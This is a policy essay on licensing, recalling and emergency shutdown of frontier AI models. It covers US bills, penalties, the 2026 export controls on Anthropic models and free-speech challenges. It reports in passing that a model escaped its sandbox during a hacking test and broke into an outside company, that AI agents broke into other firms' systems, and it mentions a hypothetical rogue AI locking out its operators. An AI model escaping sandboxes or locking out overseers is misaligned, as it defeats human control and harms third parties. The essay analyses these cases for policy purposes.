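The 2024 model act would require developers to reapply whenever they substantially changed a model or its user base. A panel of three judges would have 60 days to decide. If Larkspur made one such change a month, it would always have about two applications pending, and each improvement would reach customers two months late. If an attacker found a way around L-3's filters and the repair counted as a substantial change, the vulnerable version would stay in use while the panel reviewed the repair.

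Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer of medical software can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes in advance by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. In guidance on AI software finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and specify the test data and minimum accuracy in the plan. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it without applying again, but it has to submit a new application if it wants the software to find tumors as well.

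Larkspur's plan might allow monthly retraining if each new version were compared with the version officials had approved, not last month's, and did no better on weapons tests and no worse on safeguard tests. Larkspur could also have L-3 tested with a 24-hour limit at the start and then raise the limit whenever it liked.

Change plans suit medical software because each product has a narrow purpose and a measurable error rate. L-3 has no single purpose, and retraining could give it an ability that the planned tests don't cover. Larkspur would also decide for itself whether a change was within its plan, so officials would need to inspect a sample of those decisions.

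Combining the two methods would probably work best. A plan could cover changes whose effects the agreed tests can measure. Publishing the weights, adding tools that create new dangers, or training with much more computation should require a new application. If a repair only tightens safeguards, developers should be able to install it immediately and notify officials afterward.

The FRONTIER Act would require less than either method. A developer would have to publish a report before or when it released a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include adding a feature, giving customers a new way to fine-tune the model, and releasing the weights. The definition is somewhat circular, since someone must already have judged the risk to know whether the change needs a risk assessment. The Commerce Department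 would have 180 days to write clearer criteria, and could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a substantial modification.

### Suspension and recall

An authority can *suspend* a permit for a time or *revoke* it for good. If the model runs only on Larkspur's machines, either step can take effect within minutes, which is a problem for customers who rely on it. A hospital that uses L-3 to sort emergency patients needs a backup, which might be an earlier version of the model. A permit could require Larkspur to keep a backup ready.

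A recall of published weights would fail even if nearly everyone obeyed. If 10,000 people had downloaded L-3 and 99 percent deleted it, 100 copies would remain, and any one of them could be copied to replace those deleted. By thezvi's count, a published model would fail five of the eight criteria the 2024 model act uses to score a deployment, including plans to trace, monitor and shut down the system. The act nevertheless requires officials to weigh the benefits of open development and forbids automatic refusals. If a law permits publication at all, officials should treat a decision to allow it as final.

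Recall orders can still apply to businesses that openly offer a published model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer. It would also normally cover versions made by altering the weights, so a company couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning L-3 and renaming it. The order could be partial, for example stopping only one group of users or one method of access.

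Under S. 5616, the under secretary can prohibit a model only after a review that begins with the developer's notice, and the bill gives no express power to reopen that review. If the office cleared L-3 in March and a researcher found in June that it could design a pathogen, the office would have to persuade Larkspur to withdraw the model or rely on another law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* deals only with shutting models down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts, and to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules and have to consider milder steps as well, such as slowing a system down, disabling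 one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

The department could order a shutdown or a lesser step after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, tell its users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance by audit, remote data or inspection.

Suppose the department ordered Larkspur to shut down L-3 at noon on a Monday. Larkspur would have until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, and L-3 would stay off in the meantime. If the department hadn't answered five days later, its silence would count as a refusal under the bill. Larkspur could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. If L-3 brought in $800 million a year, a week offline would cost about $15 million in revenue.

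The department can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, so it couldn't act on a laboratory finding that L-3 was about to cause one. But the definition of an incident is broad. It doesn't require harm, and it includes any case outside structured testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding assistant that deleted a failing test instead of fixing the program might qualify. The bill requires the response to be proportionate to the incident, so a shutdown over a deleted test is unlikely, but a court would have to decide what is proportionate.

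It is also unclear which systems the bill covers. A system is covered only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means the particular model, a model launched in March would be exempt until at least the following January, but this exemption disappears if it means the company's large models together. The department could settle this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days.

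In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, just elected to his party's fourth-highest House post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Whether a president should hold such power

The 2024 model act goes much further and would let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, which only Congress could extend. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize weights, limit access to hardware or halt all frontier development. It could also take other actions consistent with the act to counter an imminent major security risk.

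The argument for this power is that a dangerous system may leave no time for legislation. thezvi asks what else a president who learned of an imminent threat should do, and considers it "rather insane" for a president to have no way to stop a project. thezvi adds that presidents already have this power in practice, so a statute would at least make it explicit, and that elections provide democratic control. Supporters of the narrower kill-switch bill say it would also help business. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown systems to brakes, which let cars go fast.

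Opponents fear that a government with emergency powers will invent reasons to use them. thezvi shares this fear but thinks that using the same power without admitting it would be worse. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless, so a shutdown plan should include a way to cut the power or the network by hand. Any switch would also be a target for hackers, who could use it to cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the model.

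The case for some emergency power is strong, but a year is too long for one person's judgment to stand. Under the FRONTIER Act, a cabinet secretary's emergency order would last 45 days at first. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify it, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Act would also be the only federal route for restricting a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so a president couldn't avoid its limits by using a vaguer law on the same grounds. The Center for AI Policy improved its plan in 2025 by adding compensation for innocent parties. A government that has to pay for wrongful shutdowns has a reason to be careful, though the risk of having to pay a large sum might make it hesitate in a real emergency.

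### What the penalties would deter

| Proposal | Penalty | For what |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Fine of at least $1 million a day | Refusing federal testing, or deploying without it |
| S. 5616 | Fine of up to $1 million a day | Any breach |
| S. 5616 | Up to 10 years in prison | Knowingly deploying a prohibited model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million | Ordinary breaches, or defying an emergency order |
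| FRONTIER Act | Fine of up to $10 million a day; criminal charges if willful | Defying an emergency order |
| 2024 model act | 10 to 25 years in prison | Knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying in an application, training after a refusal, or defying an emergency order |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Breaking or evading the ban or the pause, or attempting to |

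The same daily fine of $1 million is a minimum in S. 2938, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, and a maximum in S. 5616. If Larkspur skipped the required steps and launched L-3 90 days early, it would gain about $197 million in revenue and pay $90 million in fines. Even if running the model used up half the revenue, Larkspur would still make slightly more than it paid in fines. Daily fines of this size deter carelessness about paperwork better than they deter a deliberate early launch. A fine set as a share of revenue would deter large companies better.

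A $20 million fine is about nine times what L-3 earns in a day, so Larkspur would obey a shutdown order. A developer that earned $100 million a day might keep its model running and pay the fine. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which the company couldn't treat as a cost of doing business.

Prison deters individuals because they can't pass the penalty on to shareholders. But two of the bills punish defying the regulator more severely than never contacting it. Under S. 5616, a developer that never sends a notice can't receive a prohibition, and without a prohibition nobody risks prison. Under the 2024 model act, training after a refusal is a felony, while using or improving a frontier model without ever applying is a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year. thezvi criticizes the incentive this creates. Under either bill, a cynical executive would do better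 to avoid the regulator. Knowingly failing to apply should carry at least the same penalty as ignoring a refusal.

Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum penalty to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The maximum would probably deter most engineers who knew they were building a banned system. It would also worry engineers who couldn't tell whether their system was banned, because the sponsors' outline defines superintelligence so loosely.

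Dissolving the company, called the "corporate death penalty" in the outline, removes any hope of profiting from a violation, but it is nearly impossible to reverse. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm, which had about 85,000 employees worldwide, collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. If an AI developer were dissolved, its model weights would survive as an asset that creditors might want to sell. The outline provides for supervised destruction of superintelligence, but a law would also need a rule for the company's other models.

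Severe penalties also give a company a reason to hide its mistakes. The AI Kill Switch Act counters this by requiring officials to consider whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily, and by excusing trivial breaches that the company corrects within 30 days.

### Models that never leave the company

A deployment permit has no effect on a model that only its developer uses. S. 5616 and S. 2938 both define deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. Larkspur could run 10,000 copies of L-3 on its own research for a year without triggering either bill's deployment rules.

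DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's unreleased GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during an internal test of hacking ability. It then broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill.

That bill might not have covered the breach, because it applies only to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that this one began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. Congress could remove the doubt by specifying that a test legally ends when the model reaches a system whose owner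 hasn't agreed to take part.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use more directly. Large developers would send officials a summary of the risks every three months, and an emergency order could stop a company from using its own model or developing it further. But a developer could still start using a new model internally without getting permission first.

Requiring a permit for all internal use would go too far, because a developer has to run a model to find out what it can do. A narrower rule would allow isolated testing without a permit but require permission before a model got access to the internet or to the company's own security systems. Inspectors could check compliance using network and account records. The rule would have exempted OpenAI's test until the model escaped, so officials would also need to inspect the sandbox before a developer used it to test a model's hacking ability.

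## Approval without a licensing law: the United States in 2026

While Congress was still arguing over these bills, the Trump administration began using its existing powers to control the release of frontier models. Between June 12 and July 9, 2026, it forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own.

### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic itself had imposed the first restriction in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that would use it for defense, through Project Glasswing.

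On May 5 the administration announced that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models, according to the consulting firm EY. The agreements let officials test a model but gave them no power to stop its release.

The White House also drafted an executive order that would have asked developers for 90 days of access. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, then canceled the event. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Newsday. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

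Trump signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. It cut the 90 days to 30. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this a minor win for the industry. He found the order otherwise much like the earlier drafts and noted that companies still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

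### The text of Executive Order 14409

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to build two things, one of which was a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order mentions no other danger, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

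The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give officials access for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to other trusted partners, which may come before the public release, though press accounts usually count from the public release. If Larkspur planned to give L-3 to a few banks on February 1 and to everyone on March 1, officials could have it from January 2, about two months before the public launch.

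Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the disclaimer applies only to what is "in this section", and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls without contradicting the order. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thought officials were running a licensing system anyway could not sue them to enforce the disclaimer.

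### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

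According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described what seemed to be a narrow *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, but only orally. Anthropic objected that no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process.

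The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials still had reason to treat Fable 5 differently from older models. A wider breach would have given the public hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected partners, whereas bypassing a weaker model's safeguards gives access only to weaker abilities. On June 12 officials may not have known how widely the method worked.

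The two sides negotiated for more than two weeks. On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

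In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to commitments from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security problems proactively. In public he gave a vaguer reason, which no developer could design a test for. He wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes another part of the letter, in which Lutnick told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" to export or transfer the models. The controls were therefore an export license requirement in the ordinary legal sense. They also applied to people inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export".

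### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to offer the model at first only to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

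According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials wanted time for intelligence agencies to find threats before criminals or hostile governments could use GPT-5.6. Officials would approve customers case by case, but the eligibility criteria were unclear.

OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26. It wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, and did not mention approval. It also said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from many people, including those who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests, Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, found flaws in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level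 in its own safety framework. The government's classified threshold was not due until August, so nobody could have compared the model with it.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies."

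However, OpenAI also said that it had received a green light, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026). No law required permission, as the official said, but OpenAI had waited for it anyway. The public launch followed on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were. He welcomed government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

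### The unpublished framework

The June order made the tests classified but not the framework, so many people expected the framework to be made public. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. An official told Axios that the document was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

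Officials showed the final version to selected companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it included detailed logs of who used a model during the 30-day review and storage in high-security environments. Several officials would take part in the review instead of one responsible office. The framework covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks", but did not define either phrase. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) later cited a source who summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Participants could not photograph or scan the document, so they had to rely on memory.

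The framework left out open models, whose developers publish the weights. The exemption spares small laboratories and researchers a review, but it also covers the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. If Larkspur found the review too slow, it could avoid it by publishing L-3's weights, which would be worse for security.

Companies outside the meeting had not read the rules, so they could not follow them. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that these companies would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

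Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), was signed by the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the free-market R Street Institute as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some passages for security, but objected that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture the regulator. When Conner reviewed the matter in October, it was also unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

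### The September accord and the position in December

By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On September 29 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to work to keep their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways.

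Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. They note that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps. The accord included a statement that it might later "make sense to codify these steps", but no penalty for a company that ignored them. Amodei, who signed it, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

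The accord concerned how companies supervise themselves, so it settled none of the open questions about releases. On October 4, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but it did not settle them either. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. It began work on October 16 with a 120-day clock, which runs into February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it also told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". By December, Congress had still not passed a law on who may delay a release or on what grounds.

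### How much of a license this was

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the June actions as a de facto licensing scheme, as the Center for American Progress does. Comparing the three arrangements with an ordinary license shows where the description fits:

| Part of a license | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unclear; a reported jailbreak prompted the order | "Mythos-like" ability | Classified tests and undefined terms |
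| Review | After launch, for more than two weeks | Before the public launch | Up to 30 days of access |
| Refusal | Binding order | Request, which OpenAI followed | No express power to refuse |
| Conditions | New safeguards and promises to cooperate | Limited customers; undisclosed changes | Trusted partners get access first |
| Published criteria | None | None | None |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None | None known |
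| Reasons | No details in the letter, according to Anthropic | Only through anonymous sources | No known duty to give any |
| Appeal | Negotiation with the department | Negotiation with several offices | None known; the order creates no enforceable rights |

All four elements of a license were present in Anthropic's case. In OpenAI's case, the government made a request rather than refusing permission outright, but OpenAI had just seen it shut down a rival's product. The August framework least resembles a license, because a developer could in principle decline to take part and still release its model.

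Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains why few developers would decline. Because the tests are classified, a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose the partners who get early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. Reddy thinks it unlikely after June that a company would stay away and bet that the government would not respond. That seems right for the largest developers, but a small company that officials had never contacted might reasonably assume that the framework did not concern it.

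### The risk of favoritism

In May, before Trump signed anything, the James Madison Institute, a conservative free-market think tank in Florida, warned against "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions." It gave the example of officials asking a developer to explain why its model disagreed with federal policy. The institute preferred CAISI's existing voluntary tests.

The Center for American Progress, on the left, has a similar fear. It describes a hypothetical administration that, before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing the model of a competitor in which his family had invested. The center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

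The two companies had different relations with the administration. Anthropic, which had been fighting the Defense Department since February over being labeled a supply-chain risk, received a binding order, while OpenAI received a request. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reported.

The difference also has a less suspicious explanation. Fable 5 was already on sale, so officials who thought it dangerous had to stop it quickly, while OpenAI had been showing them GPT-5.6, which was not yet on sale, since before June 12. The delays were also fairly similar, at 18 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell how the Commerce Department would have treated OpenAI in Anthropic's position, and even a fair official could not easily answer the charge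 of favoritism.

### Whether the emergency justified it

The administration's defenders can point to its speed. The order arrived three days after the launch, and Anthropic shut both models down the same day. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, would have allowed 90 days for a first review. If the Amazon researchers' method had given users access to all of the underlying model's capabilities, waiting even a week could have let attackers into thousands of systems. Publishing the details would have taught the method to more people.

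That is a good defense of the first few days, but it does not explain why officials still gave no public account of the evidence after Anthropic had fixed the problem. They could have left out the technical details. The defense is weaker still for the August framework, which officials had 60 days to write.

Some of the urgency was also avoidable. Anthropic says that the US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so officials had some chance to object earlier. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, thought the Trump administration had dismissed the risks for too long and had not hired the experts it needed. According to PYMNTS, he said the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approval. An emergency power with an expiry date and a duty to give reasons, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would have let officials act almost as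 fast.

The episode also showed how much leverage officials have over a company that keeps its weights on its own machines. A single letter was enough to make Anthropic withdraw a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Two weeks later, OpenAI changed its launch without being ordered to, though its earlier cooperation makes it hard to say how much Anthropic's example influenced it. The same letter would have had little effect on a model whose weights were already public. It would have had none on a Chinese developer, which is why RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors.

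It is much harder to say whether the restrictions made anyone safer. The lack of a disaster during those weeks is almost no evidence. Suppose that leaving Fable 5 on sale would have carried a 10 percent chance a year of causing a serious cyberattack. The chance of getting through 18 days without one would still have been

0.9^(18/365) ≈ 0.995

or 99.5 percent. Against any attack the order prevented, one would also have to count the flaws that defenders failed to find while they had no access to the models.

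The changes to the models are better evidence, but only Anthropic described any. Its new classifier blocks one reported technique, which Anthropic says exposed only capabilities that weaker models already had. OpenAI's "many changes" could have been important or trivial. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair, so the government has at least one direct comparison that it could publish with the dangerous details removed.

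## Legal challenges to a licensing law

In June 2026 Anthropic got its models back on sale by negotiating with the Commerce Department. A company that is refused a permit under a new statute might prefer to sue, because a judge could strike down the whole statute. No court has ruled on a permit to release a frontier model, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about encryption, DVDs, power plants and pesticides.

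Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that approval regulation could survive objections based on free speech, agency power and due process if Congress drafts the law carefully. Smith (January 2024) considered which conditions a license should carry and which agency should issue it, but not whether a court would uphold the system.

### Code and weights as speech

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. A developer could argue that a model is software, that software is speech, and that a law against publishing it without permission is censorship.

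The argument that source code is speech comes from the 1990s, when export rules treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish a paper about it or its *source code*, the human-readable text that programmers write. Bernstein sued and won. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended before the rehearing, so the opinion has no legal force.

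Other courts adopted much of the earlier ruling's reasoning anyway, according to Rozenshtein (2024) in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

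Rozenshtein argues that weights don't deserve even this much protection. Programmers read one another's source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what a model's developer thinks. Weights mainly control what a machine does. In an example he borrows from the law professor Orin Kerr, handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Mark and Scher also expect courts not to protect weights, though they think courts will protect training algorithms, which engineers discuss and teach.

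Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, disagrees. He describes a language model's weights as an encoded body of human speech selected by the developer. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated compiling other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms do the compiling. Paradis also compares weights to the etchings on a CD-ROM, which nobody can read without a machine.

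Paradis is right that being unreadable doesn't by itself disqualify weights. But officials who test whether L-3 can break into a bank have no interest in which news sources Larkspur chose. His argument would be much stronger against officials who inspected training data for political balance.

The most recent appeals ruling also favors regulators. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) concerned a state ban on giving unlicensed people computer files for 3D-printing guns. The court held that the First Amendment covers some code, but that Defense Distributed had not shown that its files communicated ideas. *Is Code Protected Speech?* reports that the court set out a new five-factor test. If courts applied the ruling to AI, Larkspur would have to explain how people use L-3's weights to communicate. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing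 Case to Supreme Court* reports that Defense Distributed has taken the case to the Supreme Court, so the test may not last.

### The answers a model gives

A model's output looks more like speech than its weights do. The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, and in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights.

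Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive it. Salib, a law professor, also holds that the output is not protected speech, but he argues that a model can be a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, and that tools get weaker protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's own protected speech, without giving the model any rights.

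Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that it is (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*), but let the defendant, the chatbot company Character.AI, assert its users' rights. A mother had sued the company over her son's death. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. In *Walters*, a defamation case, a court treated output as though it were a publisher's speech, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*.

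Drafters can't rely on courts to rule that the First Amendment doesn't protect AI output. Even Salib, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield, who defend safety laws in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, agree that judges would rightly strike down a law that banned AI systems from criticizing the government.

### A release permit as a prior restraint

An official order that stops speech before publication is a *prior restraint*, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard usually drawn from that case, the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but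 the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Officials could hardly ever show that releasing L-3 was certain to cause such damage.

Mark and Scher think courts would apply the more lenient rules for administrative licenses, which come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Under them, officials need clear standards and must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. The export rules in Bernstein's case failed partly because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and set no firm deadline for a final decision.

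The fourth requirement conflicts with approval regulation, which makes the developer prove that its model is safe. Mark and Scher recommend both without explaining how they fit together. One solution is for Larkspur to supply the evidence and for the agency to defend its refusal if Larkspur sues. Congress may not even need to put that burden on the agency, because three justices in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) thought the government need not carry it when officials review an applicant's qualifications rather than the content of its speech.

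The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a court sees the permit as regulating content. A law that regulates content faces *strict scrutiny*, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Otherwise the court applies *intermediate scrutiny*, under which the law must serve an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A hacking test measures what L-3 can do, but a test of whether L-3 will write out a recipe for nerve agent is harder to classify because the danger lies in the words. Mark and Scher expect a permit law to involve both content-based and content-neutral regulation.

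Courts usually strike down laws under strict scrutiny, but not always. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either of the two groups in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think that help with biological weapons would fit this precedent well, but that some courts might find loss of control over AI too abstract.

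Salib, Rozenshtein and Bloomfield doubt that courts would apply more than intermediate scrutiny to a safety law. They defend a strict safety test even if no current model could pass it. They compare it to a ban on fires in a dry year, which also stops protesters from burning effigies. But they expect a court would reject a standard that officials had deliberately made impossible to meet.

A safety test can still affect the opinions a model expresses, because training a model not to give dangerous answers may also shift its political slant. A statute can reduce the risk by listing the dangerous abilities officials may test for and forbidding them to consider a model's political views. That would make it harder for officials to use a permit to punish a developer whose chatbot displeased the president.

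### Whether Congress gave the agency the power

Second, challengers can argue that the agency has no authority to require a permit at all. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" to push electricity production from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that those words were too vague to justify restructuring the energy market.

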